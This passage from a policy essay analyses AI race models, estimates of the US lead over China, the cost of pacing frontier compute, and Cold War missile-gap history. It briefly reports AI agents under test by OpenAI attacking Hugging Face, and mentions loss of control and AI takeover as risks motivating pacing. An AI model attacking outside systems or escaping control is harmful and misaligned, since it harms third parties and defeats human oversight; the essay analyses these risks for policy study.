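Armstrong and colleagues compared three states of knowledge: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's capability, as in the derivation above. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and $\mu$. Skill mostly decides the race when $\mu$ is large, and cutting corners mostly decides it when $\mu$ is small.

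Their formulas give the following disaster risks for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities that chance might produce:

| Enmity and spread of capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e=1$, $\mu=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such a team has an even chance of winning, so cutting safety slightly gains it little and makes its own victory more dangerous if it wins. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety. When they also know each other's, their risk-taking depends on how close they are, not how weak they are, so two very capable teams that are nearly level will both abandon their precautions.

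Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", and they state in their summary that danger increases as teams know more. But by their own formulas, telling each team about the other lowers the risk in the third row from 56% to 42%, because many weak teams learn that they are too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile. They acknowledge this exception in the body of their paper and suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and the importance of skill are low, but restricting it otherwise.

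What a particular assessment finds matters more than the average effect of assessments. With enmity at 0.5, two teams that learn they are 0.4 apart settle at a 20% risk, while two that learn they are 0.05 apart settle at 90%. The strategists' argument that measurement shows where there is room for restraint is right about the first pair. But an analyst can't know in advance which result a study will produce, and a government that commissions regular public estimates of the gap will eventually publish an alarming one.

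The third case also assumes that both sides know both capabilities and know that the other knows. A published estimate of the American lead comes close to that. The Office of Net Assessment produced a classified comparison that only one side read, which none of the three cases covers. A secret finding that the rival is far behind could let the leader relax while the follower remains unaware of how desperate its position is. It could also tempt the leader to press on. The model can't be used to determine which is more likely, because a leader in it has no reason to press on.

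### Luck and the finish line

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

(Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity.) The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small edge in performance leads to victory. With an edge of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at $m=1$, 73% at $m=5$ and 98% at $m=20$. As $m$ grows without limit, luck stops affecting who wins and the leader's safety returns to $d/e$, so the older result is a special case of the newer one.

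Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is worth more when it nearly guarantees a win. They also find that the effect of information depends largely on decisiveness, $m$. In their plotted simulation, with enmity at 0.9, letting each state see the other's capability makes the race safer when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. At $m=6$, an edge of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. A race in which states know neither side's capability is still never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own.

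This is because disclosure leads states to compete less when it reveals a wide gap between them and more when it reveals a narrow one. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the reduction in competition outweighs the increase.

Race framing can therefore do harm in a second way, because talk of a finish line implies that $m$ is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add risk. Their model assumes that both states know how decisive the race is, but they suggest that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. An official who says "the next two years decide everything" could then raise the danger even if nobody became more hostile.

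Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases are less convincing than their mathematics. They offer four, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private information. Their example of a narrow gap with public information is the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed Washington that its rival was slightly ahead. Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then made it one. Their example of a wide gap with private information is long-range missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built fast to catch up. By 1961, when Washington learned that it had been wrong, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But by their own figures the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965,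 so most of the building came after Americans knew they were ahead. Washington may have ordered some of those missiles before it learned of its lead, but the case is still poor evidence that a known lead produces restraint.

### The follower that still has a chance

In both of these models, a bigger known lead makes the leader safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that this is not always true when the race takes place over time. In their model, two states learn more about a technology each period, and each can either wait or deploy a version of it. The most powerful version a state knows how to build is also the one it understands least. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth $-e$, and a disaster is worth $-1$ to both states.

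Waiting is attractive to a state that expects to succeed eventually. A follower has less reason to expect this. If it badly wants to avoid losing and has a crude system that would probably work, it deploys that system. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely and might wait. So when enmity is high and the follower is capable, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. When enmity is low, or the follower is too weak to take that risk, it waits, and a gap is at least as safe as a tie.

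The strategists' claim that a lead makes restraint safe therefore depends on the follower. It holds when the follower has given up or never much minded losing. But a lead can make restraint dangerous when the follower is just close enough to try something reckless. Drafting tends to keep a follower in that position, because copying the leader's methods gives it technology it can use but poorly understands. To apply this result, a government would have to know what the rival could deploy today, how well it would work, and how the rival's leaders regard defeat. A net assessment in the older sense covers these questions, while a ranking of countries by how many months ahead they are does not.

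In Stafford and colleagues' model, higher enmity never lowers the risk, while changes to the other parameters sometimes raise it and sometimes lower it.

They also found that safety research can backfire. In one worked example with enmity at 0.3, neither state ever deploys its riskiest version if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but both deploy it at every stage if the chance is below about 17%. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would make an eventual disaster more likely, though further improvements would reduce the risk. With higher enmity, safety research starts to reduce the risk sooner, because bitter rivals were going to deploy the risky version anyway. This complicates the proposal by Rendall and colleagues that the United States share alignment methods with China. The case for sharing is strongest where the two sides already distrust each other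 enough to be reckless, which is also where sharing is politically hardest.

Where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse than these results suggest. A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear inspectors, examines a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, but when the prize is large, whether it holds depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. Negotiators would need a decent estimate of that gap to tell whether to try for a pact.

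### When restraint is the best reply

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival at full enmity, which is a strange way to value human extinction. If a catastrophe can be much worse for a state than losing, racing may stop being the best move even for a selfish government.

In an invented example, winning the race is worth 10 to a state, mutual restraint is worth 6 to each, losing to a safe winner is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −20 to everyone. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe, $p$, is the same whether one state races or both do. A state that races against a restrained rival then expects $10(1-p)-20p$, or $10-30p$. This is more than the 6 from mutual restraint when $p$ is below about 13%. For example, it is 8.5 at $p=5\%$ and 4 at 20%.

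| One state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, 5% risk | 6 | −1 |
| Race, 5% risk | 8.5 | 3.75 |
| Hold back, 20% risk | 6 | −4 |
| Race, 20% risk | 4 | 0 |

At 5% risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both states would be better off if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people who call an AI race inevitable usually have in mind. At 20% risk, each state does best by matching its rival, so both racing and both holding back are stable outcomes. A state should then hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. At 30% risk, it needs to be only about 41% sure.

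Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this second form, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, and argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A machine able to defeat every army would also be fatal to its owner if the owner lost control of it. It could give such an advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene, and a sudden jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Rivals who saw such a machine coming would have a reason to attack first. Even a successful project would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

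Under their illustrative payoffs, a state needs little confidence in its rival to hold back. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two values, which contradicts the text.) A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. In the invented example above, the figure was 67%. Both games are trust dilemmas, so a government that knows it is in one still doesn't know how much reassurance it needs. That depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

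Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state races despite the danger. The state sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If an intelligence report persuaded it that the chance of China building one was 5%, it would hold back. The slogan that China is already sprinting could therefore start a race that an accurate account of what China is trying to do could prevent.

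Race framing can change the other numbers too. If officials come to value winning at 20 instead of 10, the level of risk at which restraint becomes the best reply to restraint rises from 13% to 35%. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue for restraint on the grounds that racing raises catastrophic risk by more than its supporters think, partly through nuclear instability, and that the winner might not gain decisive superiority. If winning is therefore worth only 8, the threshold drops to about 7%. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, deals with the same fear of a dominant rival at less risk. That conclusion goes further than the table, because a government can choose restraint by itself but cooperation also depends on the other side. In a trust dilemma, a government still does better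 to race if it is convinced that the other side will.

The newest model puts the size of the lead and the cost of catastrophe together. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. They measure the cost of losing control, $C$, in multiples of the value of a safe win. In their harshest setting, where the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, their formulas give the following results:

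- Level rivals. Each would pause in reply to a pause once $C$ is above about 1.6. Each would pause in reply to a racing rival only once $C$ is above about 8.9, so between those values everything depends on trust.
- A lead of 0.2. The leader would pause in reply to a pause at any $C$, and even in reply to a racing rival once $C$ is above about 1.4. The follower would not join a pause until $C$ is above about 3.6.

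As the strategists say, a lead lets the leader stop much earlier. But it also makes the follower harder to persuade, and for values of $C$ between 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses while the follower races on. Above 3.6 the lead removes the problem of trust, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. So a lead helps most when both governments are already very afraid of losing control. Reducing the winner's advantage, in which Roussel and colleagues include hostility between the states, helps at every size of lead. Halving it lowers the first threshold for level rivals from 1.6 to about 0.3.

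Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful, which would make a pause feasible. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. None of it shows what a government would give up if it thought a rival was gaining. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

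### What the models take as given

In these models, researchers choose a value for enmity, $e$, and calculate what follows. The models can therefore show that a rise in enmity is dangerous, but they give no evidence that a speech or a strategy document would cause one. They do help to show how large the effect of language would have to be to matter. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, language that raised the follower's enmity by a tenth would raise the disaster risk from 60% to about 64%, which is a large increase.

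Whether softer language can reduce enmity depends partly on where the enmity comes from. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources, existing rivalry and the amount of military power the loser of the race would give up. To illustrate rivalry, they suppose that the United States would have run fewer risks with the atomic bomb if Britain had been the other country building one. Language could plausibly affect rivalry, and it could affect beliefs about how much power the loser would give up while those beliefs are uncertain. But if superintelligence really would leave the loser helpless, much of the enmity comes from the technology, and softer language would not remove it.

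The players in these models also understand the shared danger and weigh it in every choice, so the models don't cover officials who overlook it. In the invented example, such officials would race at any level of risk.

These models also don't include several companies within either state. Armstrong and colleagues allow for more than two teams, and in most of their cases adding teams increases the risk. With enmity and $\mu$ both at 1 and every team informed, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If the main competition is among American firms, a model with one American player leaves out much of the racing.

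Finally, $d$ measures how much safety the follower would have to give up to draw level, not how many months behind it is. Converting a lead in months into $d$ requires knowing how long serious testing takes and how quickly the follower can close the gap while the leader tests. If a full set of safety tests takes a year, a six-month lead covers half of it. If the follower copies the leader's last model in the meantime, the lead covers less.

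## Estimates of the American lead and the price of slowing down

Strategists say that a government that knows the size of its lead can see where it can safely hold back. Testing that claim requires estimating the lead and how much a slowdown would shrink it. The fullest attempt so far is a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Its writer concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, so Washington could regulate its AI companies without first reaching an agreement with Beijing.

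### How far behind China is

The analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates each model by its public release. This probably understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's writer adds two months to account for this, based on a personal estimate.

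Other estimates vary. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched American systems released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* put the gap at three to six months. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it might grow to nine months, because Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies were blocking attempts to copy their models.

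Some of this spread reflects real change, and some reflects when the gap was measured. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The gap would have looked smaller in the week of its release. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. That seems too strong, but the estimates run from about three months to nine, a range about as wide as the lead itself.

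### What China gains by drafting

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on why China is only seven months behind. ChinaTalk uses an explanation from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

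To improve their models, American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model repeatedly attempts a set task and learns from the results. Through distillation, a Chinese company can train its own model on the finished model's answers and get much of the benefit without paying for the trial and error. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

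ChinaTalk's writer thinks drafting behind the leader is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to do it. A follower can also buy older training data and practice environments at a fraction of their original price, learn which techniques work, or steal a model. But the observed gap of seven months plus 6.5 months from distillation is already 13.5 months, slightly more than the gap predicted from compute alone. If the other methods add much to that total, the United States must have some further advantage, perhaps in talent.

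An alternative explanation is that Chinese companies use their chips better. Anson Ho of Epoch has argued against this, saying there is no reason to expect companies short of compute to find software improvements faster than companies that can run more experiments. Chinese researchers have made important discoveries about efficiency, but American companies can adopt them too.

Drafting also has a limit, which matters if the fear is that China will overtake. A follower that learns from the leader's models can get close, but it has nothing to learn from once it is level. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models, partly because he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it difficult to surpass. (Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House.)

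The figure of 6.5 months may already be going out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says that testers who once recovered its models' hidden reasoning 54% of the time now succeed less than 1% of the time. Both figures are the companies' own, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defenses. ChinaTalk points out that a model working as a programmer shows every edit it makes, so hiding its reasoning protects coding skill least. This gap matters because coding is the skill that would let AI systems help build their successors.

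### What half the compute would cost

One way to slow down is to limit the compute that companies may use to develop more capable models. The IFP figures allow a rough calculation of the price. Sixteen to one is four doublings. If four doublings are worth 13 months and each is worth the same, then one is worth 3.25 months. When $R$ is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the lead that compute alone should produce, in months, is

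$$L = 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

Halving American compute reduces $R$ from 16 to 8 and the lead $L$ from 13 months to 9.75. The lead shrinks by only about three months because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the previous one.

How much the actual gap shrinks depends on how much Chinese companies still gain from drafting. If they still recover a fixed 6.5 months, the gap shrinks by the full 3.25 months. If they recover half of the lead that compute produces, which fits the IFP figures equally well, it shrinks by only about 1.6 months. The second assumption is probably more accurate when the gap is narrow, because a follower can learn little from a model that is barely better than its own. The table gives the remaining lead in months for three starting points: a low estimate of the gap, Epoch's average, and that average plus two months for unreleased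 models.

| Lead today | Compute halved, drafting worth a fixed 6.5 | Compute halved, drafting worth half | Compute cut to a quarter, drafting worth a fixed 6.5 | Compute cut to a quarter, drafting worth half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | none | 0.8 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

ChinaTalk judges that restrictions of this kind would reduce the American lead by a chunk but probably not eliminate it. The table supports this if the lead is seven or nine months and compute is halved once. With a lead of four months, the same halving could leave the two countries almost level. A four-month lead would also mean that another estimate in the calculation is wrong. Either drafting recovers nine months instead of 6.5, and halving compute still removes 3.25 months of the lead, or 16 times the compute is worth only 10.5 months, and halving it removes about 2.6.

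The distillation figure is the weakest assumption. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind it, which includes DeepSeek's experiments with its own models, useful but scarce. A company that distills its own model can see all of that model's reasoning, which is not fully visible to a company extracting answers from Claude through resold accounts. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation, but this is probably not independent confirmation, because Khan also works with IFP.

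The compute ratio is also uncertain. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. He may be counting different chips from IFP, which compares the leading companies. Nine to one is about 3.2 doublings, which the formula converts to a gap of 10.3 months, or 3.8 after distillation. So a disagreement over how many chips each side owns could account for most of the difference between a seven-month gap and a four-month one.

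Even an accurate ratio of American to Chinese compute can mislead, because individual companies train the models. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined that China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national effort while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The ratio that matters would then be between 1.5 and 2, a lead of only two or three months.

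The formula also applies to a single cut, after which American compute grows again at its old rate. A fixed ceiling on American compute would shrink the lead further, by another 3.25 months each time Chinese compute doubled. Fewer experiments would probably slow the discovery of better methods too. Because American methods reach China, part of that slowdown would affect both countries.

The amount of progress made in a month can also change. If AI starts to speed up AI research, companies will cover the same ground in less time, so a 16-fold advantage will be worth fewer months. A government's lead could then fall from eight months to four without the government having lost any ground.

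### Why holding back releases costs less

Governments could instead require companies to test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk's writer doesn't count this as pacing, because development inside the companies continues at full speed, but thinks American regulation is heading this way. If drafting behind American models speeds up Chinese companies by about six months, and American companies withhold each model for six more months, Chinese companies get new models to learn from about six months later, and the balance changes little.

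An example with the same figures shows why. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March. Chinese companies, which run seven months behind public releases, match it in October, nine months after the Americans finished it. Now suppose a rule delays the release by six months, to September. If Chinese companies relied on copying the released model, they would match it the following April. But if they need only 13 months from January to match it on their own, they do so in February, and the American lead grows by four months.

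The published gap, however, falls from seven months to five because trackers count from the release in September. Anyone reading only that figure would conclude that the safety rule had helped China catch up, although the true lead had grown by four months.

The result depends on Chinese companies learning mostly from released models. Spies can still steal a model before its release. If the new defenses against distillation work, Chinese companies will learn less from American models, so delaying a release will hold them back less. Delays also don't prevent accidents before release, such as the one in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the software company Hugging Face. Delays cost American companies revenue too, though ChinaTalk's writer doubts that much of it would go to Chinese firms.

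Some safeguards cost so little that these calculations hardly matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reviewed the rules then under discussion, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, and called them "relatively cheap asks". A narrow lead is not a plausible reason for a government to refuse rules like these.

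### Leads in pledges and proposals

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down on its own. He proposed using export controls to build a lead, and suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that on safety. The same share of a seven-to-nine-month lead would be about two months.

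Some companies have since made their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that sets out when it will hold a model back. According to press reports, the new version dropped a pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor can be American, so even a wide national lead over China would not be enough to make Anthropic pause. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026).

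By September 2026 Amodei was asking for much more time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, so that outsiders could check what it had promised. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
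- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated strategy could provide this time without giving up the American lead. American restraint alone is unlikely to achieve this, because the estimates put China only about 13 months behind even if it could not benefit from following the United States. A one-year American delay would use up nearly all of that lead, and a two-year delay would exceed it. His plan therefore depends on slowing China too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports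 that he wants tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and action against distillation, so that a slowdown does not let Beijing overtake.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article compares the plan with the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses while the follower sprints, and notes that the model's follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, regardless of its chip supply. This fairly describes what the follower wants, but chip controls also affect what it can do, whereas the model's players can always keep racing.

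Parrack reaches a similar conclusion to Amodei's by a different route. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can do it without losing its advantage over China. He considers a limit on research that leaves companies free to deploy AI, and concludes that the United States can accept it because the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research. American companies would keep their chips under such a limit, so Washington could lift it if China came too close. A lead of months in models is harder to recover once lost.

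The AI Futures Project has done the most to turn pacing into rules. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that a purely domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they use their compute, that auditors check the figures, and that companies then shift compute from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI rapidly improving itself, by about a year.

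The formula can be used to estimate how much such a cap might shorten the lead. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute on more capable models. Cutting that to 15% reduces it by a factor of about 4.3, or 2.1 doublings, which shortens the lead by 6.8 months if drafting is worth a fixed amount and by 3.4 months if it is worth half. On the first assumption, the cap would use up almost exactly the lead that Epoch measures.

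Larsen and Dean think even a year's delay is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want to use it to negotiate something longer-lasting. Their colleague Eli Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He was replying to Amodei (2026), whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation but still rejected a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answered the worry about China partly by saying that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety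 needs, which cannot be settled by comparing the two countries.

Two other contributions are more cautious. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause after which the United States resumes in a worse position, and complains that nobody has said how pacing would work. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, IFP's Tim Fist and Khan want Washington to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the danger proves smaller than feared, because slowing AI would also delay its benefits.

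### When a lead becomes a reason to speed up

All these calculations assume that a government can choose to give up part of its lead, but American officials have mostly described the lead as something to protect. In a clip that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to make sure it kept its lead. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also wanted to protect the lead, though he thought it was small. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In August 2025, he had put the lead at three to six months, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, he argued that the United States could not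 risk slowing down with excessive regulation.

If officials say that a wide lead must be kept and a narrow one defended, their estimate of the lead doesn't affect their conclusion. Their position makes sense if AI is framed as a race, which also gives a government a reason to use a wide lead to make sure it wins. Anthropic argues in a paper about 2028 that democracies should secure a commanding lead to avoid what it calls a destabilizing neck-and-neck contest. In the models of the last section, a leader needs only enough of a lead to stay ahead of a reckless follower, but officials who talk this way don't say how large a lead would be enough.

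A narrow lead is harder for strategists to handle, because it removes the argument for restraint when close rivals have the most reason to cut corners. If the size of the lead justifies caution, a good Chinese model can remove that justification. Estimates of the lead range from three to nine months, so supporters and opponents of a slowdown can each cite a credible figure, and each new model release gives them another. Most of the people who have calculated that the lead leaves room to slow down already wanted to do so. Their calculations may be correct, but they aren't evidence that comparing the US with China has changed anyone's mind.

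Estimates of the lead also depend on what is measured. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He points out that the comparison leaves out manufacturing, energy and alliances.

Chinese commentators object instead that American pacing is a form of containment. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in September by the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the same motive in the American companies calling for a slowdown and the officials refusing one. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said firms that find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. China Daily, another state outlet, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer,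 a researcher quoted in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

State media have their own reasons to say this, and Ma was wrong that no company would slow down at all, since OpenAI paused its largest training run for some weeks over the summer. But the reading has a basis, because Amodei proposed combining an American slowdown with measures meant to hold China back. To Beijing, a slowdown that keeps the gap constant would look much like a policy of keeping China second. This is less of an obstacle to a short American slowdown because, if the drafting argument is right, Chinese companies would lose some speed whether or not their government agreed. It matters much more for the longer slowdown that Lifland wants. He proposes that the United States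 pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and tightening export controls at the same time would weaken that signal.

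## How Cold War assessments of the Soviet Union were used

If American officials want to protect their lead in AI whether it is wide or narrow, measuring it will not change what they do. The Cold War is the best case for checking whether governments usually act the same whatever their analysts find. Washington compared itself with the Soviet Union for more than forty years and has since declassified much of what its analysts wrote, and historians now know roughly what the Soviets had. For four episodes between 1957 and 1990, the records show both the assessment and Washington's decision. For some of these, they also show whether Washington changed its decision after the assessment was corrected.

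### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later the same type of rocket put Sputnik into orbit. American analysts then forecast how many of these missiles the Soviets would deploy. Their numbers appear in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file that contains an internal review from 1968. In December 1957 they thought the Soviets could have 500 in service between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviets actually had 10 to 25, and they later lowered that estimate.

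American analysts learned a good deal about the range and accuracy of the first Soviet ICBM by following its test flights, but they could not see whether the Soviets were deploying it across the interior. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, admitted in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the evidence on numbers was fragmentary and that his analysts would rather have given none. They gave numbers because defense planners needed them. They also reasoned that failing to find launchers did not prove there were none. The CIA later concluded that the Soviets had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles while they worked on a better model. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, so the overestimate came partly from American assumptions.

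The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that forecasts of Soviet missile numbers became a "gap" when people compared them with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. The secret estimates did not include that comparison. But the administration's critics and defenders both used the estimates' conclusions in public, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

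Satellite photographs corrected the forecasts in stages. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful mission of Corona, an American spy satellite, narrowed the uncertainty in August 1960, but only a mission in late 1961 proved that Siberia was not full of ICBMs. Military Wiki, a volunteer-written reference site, reports that Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, looked at the photographs soon after taking office and said in February 1961 that he saw no evidence of a large Soviet effort.

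By the autumn of 1961, the U.S. government knew that it was ahead, but it kept building until 1967, when it had 1,054 ICBMs (Emery-Xu and colleagues date a force of that size to 1965, which is too early). One reason may be that satellites had corrected the count of existing Soviet missiles but could not show how many the Soviets would build next. In February 1962 McNamara forecast that the Soviets would have between 350 and 650 ICBMs by mid-1967. The forecast was good, since they had about 570, but by then the American force was larger than even the highest official forecast of the Soviet one.

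Fear of a growing Soviet force can therefore explain part of the American program but not its size. Washington might have built more missiles if it had gone on believing in the missile gap, though nobody can say how many more. Learning that the gap was false did not stop the program. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false gap set patterns in the nuclear arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War.

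### Action and reaction

By 1967 McNamara was arguing from the episode that arms races in general work by action and reaction, which is the security dilemma applied to weapons budgets. By this reasoning, missile defenses around American cities would lead the Soviets to add missiles until enough of them could get through.

Andrew Marshall approached the same rivalry differently in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, his April 1972 report for RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. A German translation of the report's summary, RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), shows he was willing to call the situation an arms race. He wanted the United States to work out what kind of contest it was in and decide on its own goals, and so become a strong competitor.

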